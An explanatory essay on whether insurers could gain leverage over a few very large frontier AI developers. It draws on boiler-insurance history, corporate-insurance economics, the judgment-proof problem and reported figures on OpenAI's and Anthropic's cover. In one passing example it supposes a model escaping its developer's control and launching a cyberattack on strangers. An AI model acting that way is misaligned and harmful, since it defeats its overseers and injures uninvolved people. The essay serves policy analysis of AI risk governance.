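# Insurer leverage over a handful of very large frontier AI developers

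## What insurer leverage is and how boiler insurers came to have it

Insurer leverage is an insurer's power to change how a customer behaves, which it has when the customer would be worse off refusing its terms than accepting them. American boiler insurers used it in the late nineteenth century to get factory owners to repair or scrap boilers that might otherwise have exploded. Some legal scholars now hope that insurers could do something similar with frontier AI developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. But boiler owners usually had good reason to want insurance. A developer with very large funds of its own may have much less reason to buy it, which may leave insurers with less leverage.

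### How insurance works

An insurance policy is a contract in which the customer, called the insured, pays a fixed sum, called the premium, and the insurer promises to pay for certain losses if they happen. Property insurance pays for damage to what the insured owns, such as a factory. Liability insurance pays what the insured owes to people it has harmed, and usually the cost of defending the lawsuit. One policy can cover both. Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* reports that by about 1916 a single boiler policy covered the owner's property, other people's property, and claims for death and injury.

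Policies rarely pay for everything. The retention is the part of a loss that the insured pays before the insurer pays anything, and the policy limit is the most the insurer will pay. Suppose a policy has a retention of $1 million and a limit of $10 million above the retention, and a court orders the insured to pay $15 million. The insured pays the first $1 million, the insurer pays the next $10 million, and the insured pays the remaining $4 million. An exclusion is a clause that removes a kind of loss from cover, so if one applied to this loss, the insured would pay all $15 million.

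Insurance creates moral hazard, meaning that a firm has less reason to take care once someone else pays for its losses. Insurers therefore use limits, retentions and exclusions to leave part of the loss with the firm, so that it still has some reason to take care (Baker and Swedloff, 2013, *Regulation by Liability Insurance*).

Insurers also buy insurance themselves. This is reinsurance, and it lets them pass on part of their own risk and so sell more cover than their own capital would support. Capacity, the amount of cover that insurers together are willing and able to sell for a risk, still has a ceiling. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, traces it to capital: the more an insurer's losses swing from year to year, the more money it must hold in reserve. (Trout works for a company in the business of insuring AI risk.)

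A firm that dislikes an insurer's terms can self-insure, which means paying losses from its own funds. It can also set up a pure captive, an insurance company that one firm owns and that insures only that firm and its affiliates. Or it can join with others in a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, as New England factory owners did to cover one another against fire. Trout objects that a pure captive answers to the firm it would have to restrain. A mutual is much more independent because no single member controls its board.

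### Five ways to influence a customer

An insurer can require only so much before the customer is better off without the policy. Suppose a mill owner would pay up to $100 a year for a policy that costs $40. The insurer can require repairs that cost the owner up to $60 a year, ignoring any benefit from the repairs themselves. That limit falls to zero if a second insurer sells the same policy at the same price without requiring repairs, however badly the owner needs insurance. It is also zero for a firm that values the policy at no more than its premium.

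Within that limit, an insurer can influence a customer by refusing cover, pricing by risk, attaching conditions, inspecting, and controlling claims. Each method depends on a different aspect of the customer's situation.

Refusing to insure a customer is the bluntest form of leverage, and it works best when the customer cannot carry on without a policy. Most American states forbid driving without liability insurance, and Logue (2015) adds in *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate* that it is difficult or impossible to practise law, medicine or engineering without it. Where neither law nor custom requires a policy, refusal hurts only a customer that fears an uninsured loss and cannot find another insurer. Refusal also costs the insurer a premium, so it is easiest for an insurer with many customers.

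Pricing by risk requires less of the customer. It works only if the customer notices the cost of the premium and the insurer can tell a careful firm from a careless one. Customers can even learn from discounts which precautions work. But Baker and Swedloff describe pricing as having rather little effect in the market for policies that protect public companies and their directors against shareholder lawsuits. Premiums there vary only modestly with risk, and insurers give no discounts for specific precautions.

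According to Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, insurers can also make cover depend on certain safety practices and refuse a claim when the insured has broken the policy's terms. This changes behaviour only if the customer cares about the payout. A firm that could meet the loss out of a few weeks' income might sign the policy, neglect the safety practices and risk having a claim refused.

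Inspection works only if the customer lets the inspector in and the inspector knows something the customer does not. Insurers often do know more, because they see the claims of many firms. They also have a financial stake in their advice. Baker and Swedloff point out that an insurer pays for a covered loss whether its advice was good or bad, while a consultant pays only if someone can prove negligence. Even so, a customer may not want the advice. Baker and Swedloff repeat the story of an insurance executive who prepared detailed safety recommendations for a corporate customer, which sent them back because it did not want them in its files.

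Control of claims matters after harm has occurred. Many liability policies let the insurer run the legal defence and decide whether to settle. By handling claims, the insurer also learns how accidents happen. Baker and Swedloff report that insurers generally have exclusive control under the policies they sell to households and small businesses, while larger firms often run their own defence but leave the insurer a strong say over settlement.

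Scholars disagree about how much insurers improve safety. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that insurers have information that regulators lack and could do better than government in some areas. Trout (2025) argues that insurers reduce harm only if their efforts outweigh the moral hazard their policies create. Trout also notes that many large firms buy insurance they could do without, because it comes with expert loss prevention and claims handling. These services give an insurer something to offer a rich customer, though the customer can presumably buy much of the same expertise elsewhere.

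### Steam boilers

The first four of these methods are easiest to see in boiler insurance. In the 1850s a boiler exploded in the United States about every four days, according to the history published by the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, now called HSB. Many people considered the explosions acts of God.

A group of young men in Hartford, Connecticut, began meeting in 1857 to discuss practical science. According to Woodward's *Insurance in Connecticut*, an admiring history from 1897, they knew of an association in Manchester, England, that inspected boilers and certified the sound ones, but paid the owner nothing if a certified boiler burst. The Hartford group wanted to combine inspection with a guarantee, so that both the owner and the inspecting company would lose money in an explosion. An English company had begun doing this in 1859, by Fitch's account. The Hartford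 company followed in 1866 and was the only boiler insurer in the United States until 1883.

The company had hardly any leverage at first. Woodward writes that most people thought the new policies were a useless novelty. The first president tried to resign after a few weeks, and one director after another sold his shares. The danger of explosions was real, but owners who thought them unavoidable, or unlikely to happen to them, felt little need for a policy. The next president, J. M. Allen, spent years creating demand. By early 1869 the company had 2,500 boilers under its care, according to its own report, printed in Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*. By the time Woodward was writing, it insured about 62,000.

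These boilers stood in sawmills, ironworks, power stations and street railway plants, and some only heated buildings. Most of the policies were small. Fitch cites an early one that insured a plant with two boilers for $4,000, at $40 a year. It covered each boiler for $750 and the machinery and buildings for $2,500. In 1896 the company took in $910,054 in premiums, just under $15 a boiler. Woodward counts boilers, not owners, and many plants had several boilers, so there were fewer customers than boilers, but how many is unclear. Some customers were large. *Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection & Insurance Company v. Pabst Brewing Co* concerned an explosion at a large Milwaukee brewery, for which the two sides agreed on damages of $97,500.

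An owner without a policy stood to lose a great deal. A small proprietor was often close enough to his boiler that one explosion could destroy his building and kill him. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* gives Hartford Steam Boiler's count for 1880, when explosions killed 259 people and injured 555, and sawmills and other woodworking mills had more of them than any other kind of business. The company's magazine, *The Locomotive*, printed a monthly list of explosions that didn't distinguish insured boilers from uninsured ones. The list for November 1889 included a Kentucky distillery with $7,500 of damage, a New Jersey steelworks with $15,000, and a Wisconsin sawmill that was a total loss and whose owner, James Scott, was not expected to live.

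The company inspected each boiler before issuing a policy. If the inspector found a dangerous defect, the owner had to repair it before the company would proceed. In February 1869 its inspectors examined 332 boilers and found 226 defects, 26 of them dangerous. One inspector tapped a corroded plate and his hammer went through it. The company condemned four boilers that month and reported that their owners were replacing them. Public inspections, where they existed, tended to miss such defects because officials used only a water-pressure test.

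Price played a much smaller part. The company's early rates rose with steam pressure, from 1 to 1.5 per cent of the sum insured, but Fitch writes that pressure no longer mattered much by the early 1880s. If boiler insurers doubted a boiler's safety, they would not insure it at any price.

After issuing a policy, the company usually sent inspectors four times a year, mostly unannounced. It could not compel an owner to make a repair, but it could cancel the policy at once, and few owners held out until it did. If the boiler then exploded, the owner would be uninsured and would face the injured and the bereaved in court after ignoring an expert's warning. The company gave up perhaps $15 or $40 a year in premiums by cancelling.

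According to Woodward's figures for 1896, the company's 225 inspectors reported 12,988 dangerous defects and condemned 663 boilers. Only about one insured boiler in ten thousand exploded that year, roughly six in all, and losses came to $87,078, less than a tenth of premiums. Inspection was the largest expense in the business, taking about half of premium income in Fitch's time. The low explosion rate can't be credited entirely to inspection, because the company had turned away the worst boilers and its customers may have been more careful owners to begin with. The condemned boilers are better evidence of what inspection achieved, because people had been running them, often without knowing the danger.

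Owners had reasons besides fear of loss to insure with the company. It analysed their water and drew up plans for new boilers, and Woodward claims that many large plants built to its plans soon saved enough on fuel to cover their whole cost. The federal Circuit Court, E. D. Pennsylvania, in *Bradley and Wife v. Hartford Steam-Boiler Inspection & Ins. Co*, also described a statute under which Philadelphia's chief inspector was to accept the company's certificates, so one visit could satisfy both the insurer and the city.

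Boiler policies covered far less than a catastrophe could cost. For years insurers considered about $5,000 per boiler the proper amount of coverage. When a boiler exploded at Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905, 58 people died and property worth about $250,000 burned. An insured owner therefore still had much to lose from an explosion, which probably kept moral hazard low.

Railroads were among the largest companies of their time, and Fitch writes that their locomotive boilers were mostly uninsured. He adds that their losses were very heavy, with many explosions on the country's main lines. Fitch does not explain why they went without insurance, though an obvious guess is that a big railroad could absorb the loss of a locomotive. The pressure to make these boilers safer came from the government rather than from insurers. Explosions fell after the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal regulator,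 required its own approval of how the boilers were designed, built and inspected, though Fitch had only a year or two of figures.

### The frontier AI developers

Trout's 2026 article names three frontier AI developers: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The list would still be short if it included Meta, SpaceX's AI division and the leading Chinese laboratories. By contrast, the Hartford company insured 62,000 boilers in 1897 and, now called HSB, serves more than five million insured locations in the United States. An insurer with five AI developers as customers would lose a fifth of them by refusing one.

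The difference in wealth is just as large, though it takes different forms at different developers. Google DeepMind belongs to Google, which Trout lists with Microsoft among the very large companies that already insure themselves through pure captives. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such parent, and Trout reports that they cannot buy as much cover as they need because insurers balk at the multibillion-dollar lawsuits they face. All three are far richer than the owner of a sawmill, but any of them might still be judgment-proof in a catastrophe, meaning that it would have too few assets to pay for all the harm it was liable for. Trout illustrates the sums involved with NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that cost about $10 billion worldwide.

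## Economic theory of when a rich firm needs an insurer

A mill owner who would pay $100 for a $40 policy will put up with $60 of repairs to get it. The same arithmetic applies to a frontier AI developer. Let V be the most a firm would pay for a policy, P the premium, and A what the firm would gain from its best alternative policy, or zero if it has none worth buying. The insurer's leverage, in dollars a year, is

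L = (V − P) − A.

The firm will adopt a safety measure that the insurer demands if the measure's net cost is no more than L. The net cost is what the measure costs minus what the firm saves through fewer accidents or a lower premium.

Much of V and much of P are the same money. Call the average yearly claims E. The insurer must charge E plus a loading, K, which pays for its staff, capital and profit. The firm values the policy at E, because it would otherwise pay those losses itself, plus any further benefit, B, that it gets from having insurance. E cancels out, so for a firm with no other insurer to turn to,

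L = B − K.

The promise to pay claims therefore gives an insurer no leverage by itself. Shavell (1986) similarly notes in a footnote to *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a firm that could pay the whole loss, and cares only about its average result, is indifferent to a policy priced at E. Since real insurers charge more than E, such a firm would rather not buy. The argument that the premium and the expected claims cancel out also assumes that the firm and the insurer agree about the odds of a loss and that the firm would bear the loss itself. Neither assumption can be relied on for a frontier AI developer.

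### Why shareholders do not need the firm to insure

People buy insurance because they dislike risk. A company's shareholders dislike it too, but they can reduce it more cheaply by owning small pieces of many companies. Suppose an investor has $5 million spread evenly over 500 companies, each worth $10 billion, and each company has a 1-in-500 chance every year of losing $500 million in an accident. About one company a year has the accident, and it costs the investor $500. If every company instead pays $1.4 million a year to insure against an average annual loss of $1 million, the investor's share of the premiums is $700 a year. On average, she pays an extra $200 a year to smooth out losses that were only a tiny part of her wealth.

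In *On the Corporate Demand for Insurance*, Mayers and Smith (1982) start from the point that a dislike of risk cannot explain why companies with many shareholders buy insurance if their owners can diversify. Yet these companies buy a great deal of it. Businesses accounted for 45.8 per cent of the premiums American property and liability insurers wrote in 2013, according to Seigfreid's synopsis of the article.

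The argument doesn't work for owners who cannot diversify, such as a mill owner with all his money in the mill, or a founder or employee whose wealth is mostly shares in one private company. It works well for Google, whose shareholders can and do hold many other investments.

### Why firms buy insurance anyway

Mayers and Smith looked for other sources of B, the most obvious being bankruptcy. A firm that cannot pay its debts loses more than the original accident cost it, because it must also pay lawyers, sell assets in a hurry and lose customers. Insurance is worth buying if it saves more of these costs, on average, than the insurer charges in loading. Seigfreid's example is a firm whose single warehouse makes up a large part of its assets. Bankruptcy costs also grow more slowly than the firm, so avoiding them is worth proportionately less to a big firm. For a very rich firm, this benefit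 is close to zero for any loss of ordinary size.

Debt creates a related problem even when the firm survives. Suppose a firm owes its lenders $100 million, and a fire reduces what it owns to $70 million. Rebuilding would cost $30 million and add $40 million of value. The owners would put in $30 million and be left with only $10 million after repaying the lenders, so they refuse, although rebuilding is worthwhile. Lenders who expect this will charge more interest or make the borrower insure, which is why bond contracts often require insurance. But more debt does not always mean more insurance. *Corporate Insurance with Safety Loadings*, a note from the University of Regensburg, corrects an earlier paper on this point. A firm generally insures when it has a little risky debt, but whether a heavily indebted firm does so depends on the size of the loading. A developer with little debt and plenty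 of cash doesn't need insurance to make it rebuild.

Tax can also favour insurance. If the tax rate is the same at every level of profit, a firm expects to pay the same tax, ignoring interest, whether it deducts its premiums or its uninsured losses. But a firm that loses more in one accident than it has earned in several years may be unable to use the whole deduction. Insurance replaces that large deduction with small yearly ones. A very profitable company gains little from this because it can deduct a large loss immediately, and a developer with no taxable profit cannot immediately use either deduction.

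Insurers also sell services, such as claims handling and inspection. They handle claims more cheaply than most firms because they handle so many, and a firm with frequent claims gains the most. Mayers and Smith use this to explain why some firms have bought liability cover for accidents that had already happened. An insurer with its own money at stake has a reason to negotiate a good settlement. Managers paid by results may put off safety spending until after they retire, so owners may want an outsider to inspect the firm. Rich firms can benefit from both services, and inspection may even be worth more in a big company, where scattered shareholders see little of what managers do. But a rich firm can buy these services separately, so they probably add only modestly to B.

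The remaining reasons to insure come from outside the firm. A regulated utility can pass the loading on to its customers through the prices its regulator allows, but AI developers have no such arrangement. A law or contract may also require a firm to insure. Such a requirement can apply to a rich firm as much as to a poor one, unless it lets the firm rely on its own balance sheet instead.

Large companies buy more insurance than the diversification argument alone would suggest. *Corporate Demand for Insurance*, by Michel-Kerjan, Raschky and Kunreuther, studied more than 1,800 large American corporations and found that demand for terrorism cover was not very different from demand for property cover, and was less sensitive to price. If a company hardly cuts its cover when the price rises, it would presumably accept some safety requirements of similar cost. This is evidence that insurers have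 leverage over large corporations in general, but not specifically over the handful with the most cash. It also concerns the insurance market as a whole, and a single insurer that makes demands still has to worry about A, the offer from its rivals.

*Is the Demand for Corporate Insurance a Habit*, a study of insurance that protects directors and officers against lawsuits, argues that companies buy this cover out of habit rather than as part of a careful plan to manage risk. Habit would give an insurer some leverage, but that leverage would be fragile, because a demand for an expensive safety measure could well make a finance director ask why the company has the policy.

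### A mill and a developer

The figures below are illustrative. The mill's boiler accounts for half of its owner's wealth. The developer has $40 billion in cash, and an insurer offers it a liability policy with a $300 million limit and no retention. In this simplified example, any claim uses up the whole policy, and neither firm can get a better offer elsewhere.

| | Mill | Developer |
|---|---|---|
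| Assets | $20,000 | $40 billion |
| Loss the policy would pay | $10,000 | $300 million |
| Loss as a share of assets | 50% | 0.75% |
| Chance of the loss each year | 1% | 2% |
| Average yearly claims (E) | $100 | $6 million |
| Premium (P) | $140 | $9 million |
| Loading (K) | $40 | $3 million |
| Yearly value of avoiding financial distress | $80 | $0 |
| Yearly value of inspection and claims services | $10 | $1 million |
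| Leverage (L) | $50 | −$2 million |

The $80 in the mill's column is one per cent of $8,000, the further loss the owner is assumed to suffer after an uninsured explosion because he could not borrow enough to reopen quickly. The insurer can therefore ask for repairs costing up to $50 a year, and more if the owner also dislikes risk, as he probably does.

The developer would be $2 million a year better off without the policy, even before the insurer asked for anything. A higher risk wouldn't give the insurer more leverage, because for a developer that could easily pay the loss, it mainly makes the policy more expensive. If the chance of a claim rose to 10 per cent and the premium rose in proportion, the loading would be $15 million and leverage would fall to minus $14 million.

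An outside requirement could change this quickly. If the developer would lose $50 million a year in profit from customers who insist that it carry insurance, the insurer's leverage becomes $48 million. That might pay for an outside audit and a larger security team, but it would not pay for a one-month delay to a new model if the delay cost the developer several hundred million dollars. The most drastic precautions in AI development are likely to be delaying or withholding releases, which can cost far more than repairing a boiler.

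A much larger policy, covering a loss of $20 billion or half of the developer's assets, could also put it in something like the mill owner's position. Trout's 2025 article takes that figure as the most cover any company has assembled from commercial insurers across all its policies. A loss that size could force the developer to cancel computing contracts or raise money on bad terms, so it would have a good reason to insure, especially if it had already committed most of its cash to new data centres. This fits Trout's later report that OpenAI and Anthropic want more cover than they can buy. But if insurers are unwilling to sell that extra cover, they cannot influence developers by threatening to withhold it.

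### If the firm can pay, it may not need an insurer

A firm that insurers cannot influence may already have good reason to be careful. Suppose a developer with $40 billion might cause $10 billion of harm and would be legally required to pay for all the damage. A safety measure costing $20 million a year would cut the yearly chance of that harm from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. This would save the developer an average of $50 million a year in damages, so it should adopt the measure even if no one insists.

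Let x be what the firm spends on safety, p(x) the chance of an accident, and h the harm. Society does best when x + p(x)h, the cost of safety plus the average harm, is as small as possible. Strict liability makes a firm pay for harm whether or not it was careless, so a firm with enough assets to pay bears this same total. It spends on safety until one more dollar would reduce average harm by only a dollar. Economists call this amount of spending the efficient level of care.

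Insurance could then make matters worse. If an insurer agreed to pay the whole $10 billion and could not tell whether the developer had adopted the measure, the developer would save $20 million by skipping it. Trout accepts this logic and argues that insurers can reduce harm overall only where something has already distorted the firm's incentives, because otherwise they have nothing to improve on.

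The argument is weaker still for insurance against harm to a developer's own customers. Shavell's later article on compulsory cover, discussed below, points out that customers who know about expected harm take it into account when deciding what to buy. A developer whose coding agent keeps breaking its users' software will lose sales long before a court orders it to pay damages. Harm to strangers, such as the victims of a cyberattack by a model that has escaped its developer's control, doesn't reduce sales in the same way.

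This is a good argument, but it holds only if the firm has enough money to pay for the worst harm it might cause, the courts make it pay, and its managers judge the risk correctly and care about what happens after they leave.

### When the loss exceeds the firm's equity

Shavell's 1986 article deals with the first of these conditions. In his simplest example, a person with $30,000 causes $100,000 of harm. The person can lose only $30,000, so the remaining $70,000 has no effect on how careful he is. The same is true of a company, because its owners can normally lose no more than its equity (what it owns minus what it owes).

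Suppose a developer with $40 billion of equity might cause $200 billion of harm, and a safety measure costing $500 million a year would cut the annual chance of this from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The measure prevents an average of $1 billion of harm a year, so it is worth having. But the developer can lose no more than its equity, so the measure saves it only $200 million a year (0.5 per cent of $40 billion), and it will not buy the measure. Its equity would have to exceed $100 billion before the measure paid for itself.

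A firm with equity y, smaller than h, minimises x + p(x)y instead of x + p(x)h. The efficient firm spends until the last dollar lowers the chance of an accident by 1/h, while the judgment-proof firm stops when the last dollar lowers it by 1/y, which is larger. Because each extra dollar spent on safety lowers the risk less than the one before, the judgment-proof firm stops sooner and spends too little. The shortfall depends on how the risk responds to spending. If the chance of an accident were inversely proportional to safety spending, the developer would spend about 45 per cent of the efficient amount.

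A judgment-proof firm may also take on projects that cost society more than they earn. Suppose the developer could earn $700 million a year from a project that carries this risk. Without the safety measure, the project causes an average of $2 billion of harm a year, but the developer counts only $400 million of that, so it goes ahead. Even with the measure, the project would cost society $1.5 billion a year, more than twice what it earns. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage because the utility has only $100 million to lose.

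The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, which makes a firm pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. If the courts would regard the $500 million measure as reasonable care, adopting it removes the developer's liability. The developer then adopts it once its equity exceeds $50 billion, half the figure under strict liability. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) examines how the comparison changes when care costs money and not just effort. A firm that goes bankrupt would have lost the money it spent on safety anyway, which makes safety slightly cheaper for a firm at risk of bankruptcy, but the effect is tiny for disasters with a chance of about 1 per cent a year.

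Shavell shows why a firm facing a ruinous loss may not want to insure. A policy covering the full $200 billion would cost at least $2 billion a year, which is 1 per cent of the harm. Without insurance, the developer loses an average of only $400 million a year, since it can never lose more than its $40 billion. If it insured, it would pay an extra $1.6 billion a year to protect other people. In the formula, V is $400 million and P is $2 billion. E no longer cancels out, because the firm would never have paid most of the claims itself.

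A small policy is no better. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) gives the example of someone with $10,000 who has a 10 per cent chance of causing $50,000 of harm. Uninsured, he expects to lose $1,000. If he pays $100 for $1,000 of cover, he expects to lose $1,090, because if the harm occurs, the insurer's money goes to the victims and he still loses everything he has left. A $300 million policy would be equally useless to a developer facing $200 billion in claims. Owners who strongly dislike risk may still buy full cover if the firm's assets are not far below the possible harm. Shavell finds that they buy none if assets are below some critical level.

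A very rich firm has little use for insurance against losses it could easily pay, or against losses so large that most of the cost would fall on others. Insurance is useful for losses in between, which would seriously hurt the firm but not greatly exceed its assets. For a developer with tens of billions of dollars, that range begins roughly where commercial insurers run out of capacity.

The number of judgment-proof developers depends on the size of the disaster. Trout used $20 billion because that was about as much as insurers could cover. On his 2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could have paid, while many startups could not. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic might have survived by raising more money, if their investors did not panic. The startups have changed a great deal since then. His test shows how far insurance could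 help, but a developer that passes it might still be unable to pay for a $200 billion disaster. A rich firm's victims may also go unpaid because, as Shavell notes, firms can sometimes shield assets from liability. A parent company might try to do this by putting a dangerous activity in a subsidiary with little money.

### Other reasons a solvent firm may take too little care

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout gave developers' inability to pay as his first reason for compulsory insurance. By 2025 he had changed his mind about its importance. He doubts that the chief executives of OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash at all times in case of an accident. This appeals to intuition, but the point is fair, because the judgment-proof model assumes that a firm cares only about the money it has now,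 and the leaders of these companies plainly care about other things.

Even a developer that is not judgment-proof and estimates the risk correctly may test too little, because releasing first wins customers from rivals. Suppose a month of extra testing costs a developer $500 million in wages and idle computers, plus $4.5 billion in future profits from customers who go to a rival that releases first. The testing prevents $1 billion of expected harm, for which the developer would have to pay in full. Society should want the testing, because most of the lost $4.5 billion moves to the rival. But the developer would lose $5 billion by testing and avoid only $1 billion in expected liability, so it releases the model without the extra month.

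Trout argues that the race also affects what kind of safety work developers do. Customers notice when a chatbot invents facts, so fixing that brings in business, but they cannot easily notice a lower chance of a rare catastrophe. He cites reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The survey is consistent with his account, though researchers' opinions are weaker evidence than a measurement of underinvestment. Startups have an additional problem, for which Trout draws on a model by the economists Evans and Gilpatric. In the model, a firm takes too little care if it is more likely to fail because of poor profits than because of a lawsuit, and may take too much care if lawsuits are the greater threat.

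An insurer that only charged a fair price for risk would not stop the race. The developer in the example already faces the full $1 billion of expected harm, and would pay the same amount as a premium. To change the decision, the insurer would have to make testing a condition of cover, and the developer would have to value the policy at more than the cost of delay. Trout expects insurers to set a minimum safety standard here, but they can do so only if they have leverage from a source other than pricing.

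Safety research is more promising for an insurer. Suppose a research project costs $100 million and would save each of five developers $40 million in expected losses. The project is worth $200 million in total, but a developer that paid for it alone would lose $60 million, and its rivals would get the results free. An insurer that covered all five developers for those losses could pay for the project and come out ahead, as car insurers have done by jointly funding crash-test research. The developers would first have to buy enough cover that the savings went to the insurer. Competing insurers could also have the same problem as the developers, with each waiting for another to pay.

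Developers also share a reputation. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, public and regulatory hostility hurt the whole American nuclear industry. If a similar AI accident cost five equally sized developers $100 billion in lost business, the one responsible would lose only $20 billion, and the law would not normally make it compensate its rivals. Even if all five meant well, an independent 5 per cent chance of each wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe would mean about a 23 per cent chance that at least one would do so. Trout sees a mutual insurer as a possible answer, because developers that insured one another would have a reason to police one another.

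Overconfidence affects both the firm's care and its demand for insurance. If the developer in the table thought the chance of a claim was 0.5 per cent when it was really 2 per cent, it would value the claims payments at $1.5 million instead of $6 million, and leverage would fall from minus $2 million to minus $6.5 million. Trout's 2024 paper suggests that the most successful developers may be those that most underestimate the danger, since they move fastest. A premium would show them someone else's estimate every year. Insurers have hardly any data on AI catastrophes, as Trout admits, so their estimates might be poor too. But they look for rare disasters as part of their business, and lose money if they consistently underestimate them.

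Trout's list also includes the expectation of a government rescue. If officials consider a developer vital to the economy or national security, they may lend it money, give it contracts or pay for the emergency response after a disaster. The developer then expects to lose less than its equity and behaves as if it were poorer than it is. Trout notes that a disaster might instead lead the government to punish the industry, and the more developers expect that, the less they will count on a rescue.

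Managers may discount these dangers because they will probably have left before a rare accident happens. An annual premium would make the firm pay some of the cost while they are still in charge. But that helps only if the firm has insurance, and overconfident, hurried or judgment-proof firms are the least likely to buy it.

### Requiring insurance or assets

A government can raise V in the formula by requiring developers to carry insurance, since a developer that lost its policy would then lose the business. A developer that makes $5 billion a year from an activity would pay up to that amount to be allowed to continue. However, the mandate does not directly change A, so a rival insurer with fewer safety conditions can still undercut one that demands more. Insurers therefore gain a great deal of leverage as a group, but each may have very little. This is one reason Trout favours a specialised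 insurer without competitors.

Shavell's 2005 article shows that the effect of compulsory cover on safety depends mainly on whether the insurer can see how careful the firm is. Suppose a firm has $100,000 and might cause $1 million of harm. If it is uninsured, reducing the chance of harm by a tenth of a percentage point saves it $100 in expected liability. If it must carry $500,000 of cover, and the insurer adjusts the premium to match the risk, the same precaution saves it $500 in premiums. The firm still has no more than $100,000 to lose, but it now pays in advance for part of the harm its victims would otherwise have borne.

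The same reasoning would help with the $200 billion disaster if insurers could sell enough cover. If the developer had to insure the $160 billion that it could not pay itself, the $500 million safety measure would save it $800 million in premiums and $200 million of its own expected losses, so it would adopt the measure. With only $20 billion of cover, the most that insurers can provide, the measure would save it $100 million in premiums and $200 million of its own expected losses, which is less than the measure costs. A discount for safe behaviour would therefore not change this developer's decision. The insurer would have to make the measure a condition of cover.

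If the insurer cannot observe care, compulsory cover can make a firm less careful, for two reasons. The first is ordinary moral hazard. In Shavell's example, a person with $200,000 who causes $100,000 of harm pays all of it if uninsured, but only $20,000 with $80,000 of cover. The second applies to someone who would go bankrupt even with insurance. If the harm is $1 million and the cover $500,000, the person loses everything either way, but after paying a premium of, say, $30,000, he has only $170,000 to lose and so slightly less reason to be careful. In the extreme case of Shavell's 1986 model, where firms must insure against the whole loss and insurers cannot observe care, firms take no care at all.

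Because of this, Shavell also considers requiring firms to own a minimum amount of assets. In one of his examples the possible harm is 100, and a precaution costing 2.49 reduces its chance from 15 to 10 per cent. People with assets of 50 take the precaution, because it reduces their expected loss by 2.50. People with assets of 20 do not, because it saves them only 1. Requiring assets of 50 keeps out the careless group without changing the other group's behaviour. If people can meet the requirement with insurance, it must be more than about 87 to keep the careless group out. Those with assets of 50 then have to buy cover, and after paying the premium they have less than 46.34 to lose. The precaution now saves them less than 2.32, so they stop taking it.

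Requiring firms to hold minimum assets could also exclude some that should be allowed to operate. A chemical plant might be able to cause millions of dollars of damage but cause only $100,000 on average, and an owner who can pay $100,000 might deserve to operate even without millions in the bank. In AI, the requirement would keep out small startups but not affect the richest companies. Trout points out that it would also do nothing about the race for market share.

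Most of the laws Shavell examined let a firm choose between insurance and assets, so they are financial-responsibility rules, not strict insurance mandates. His model predicts that anyone whose own assets already meet the requirement will buy no cover. If a law demanded $1 billion from a developer with $40 billion, the developer would comply by showing its accounts. It would buy insurance only if the rule didn't count its own assets. Such a rule could weaken the developer's incentive to prevent accidents if it could already pay for the harm. With $10 billion of compulsory cover against a $15 billion loss, and an insurer that couldn't judge its precautions, the developer would bear only $5 billion of the loss and have a third as much incentive to prevent it as before.

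Much therefore depends on what an insurer can observe. Shavell thought insurers could cheaply check whether a firm had installed a safety device, but would find it harder to judge how well a nuclear utility trained its operators. Boilers were close to the easy case, since an inspector could test the plates by tapping them. An AI developer's precautions include both kinds. An insurer could confirm that the developer had locked down access to its most powerful model or run a particular test. It would find it much harder to learn whether the people running the test had enough time, or whether anyone would have delayed the release if the result had been bad.

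## What filings and market reports show about developers' cover

The $300 million policy in the example above is about the size of OpenAI's real cover, and possibly larger. In the Financial Times article *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, Criddle and Harris (2025) reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks with help from Aon, the world's second-largest insurance broker. A broker finds insurers willing to sell a policy but does not pay the claims. Dey, who summarised the article for Reuters, adds that another source thought the true figure was much lower. The sources all agreed that OpenAI had far less cover than it needed.

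These figures come from unnamed sources, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about them. They are also more than a year old, so OpenAI may have bought more insurance since. But the sources who disagreed about the size of the policy agreed that it was much too small. According to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), OpenAI was then facing copyright claims from authors and The New York Times that could run to billions of dollars, as well as a lawsuit from the family of a teenager who died by suicide and had allegedly been using ChatGPT.

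OpenAI and Anthropic also had ordinary business insurance. Trout's 2025 article describes three kinds of policy that might pay for harm caused by an AI system. Technology errors and omissions insurance covers mistakes such as a bug written by a coding agent, and sometimes copyright claims. General liability insurance might pay if an AI system inside a physical product injured someone. A few cyber policies might pay if a carelessly built agent left a security hole in a customer's software. Hardly any of these policies mentioned AI, but courts tend to read unclear wording in the policyholder's favour. Brokers therefore expected existing policies to cover most or all kinds of AI loss that had occurred so far, though insurers had begun adding AI exclusions.

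Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude some catastrophes, including war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. A policy may also pay less for one claim than its total limit. In Trout's example, a technology company with a limit of $5 million per claim has a data breach that affects 100,000 customers, who file 50 lawsuits. Because all the lawsuits arise from one error, they count as one claim, and the insurer pays at most $5 million. If OpenAI's cover has a similar limit, its insurers would pay less than $300 million for a single disaster.

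### How Anthropic paid for its copyright settlement

Anthropic has already had a loss much bigger than OpenAI's reported cover. A group of authors sued it over its use of their books, and in September 2025 a federal judge in California gave preliminary approval to a $1.5 billion settlement. Dey reports that Anthropic was paying partly from its own funds. A year later, Sellers (2026) confirmed in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance had not paid the whole amount. This suggests that insurers paid some of it, but probably not most. A policy as large as OpenAI's would have covered at most a fifth of the settlement.

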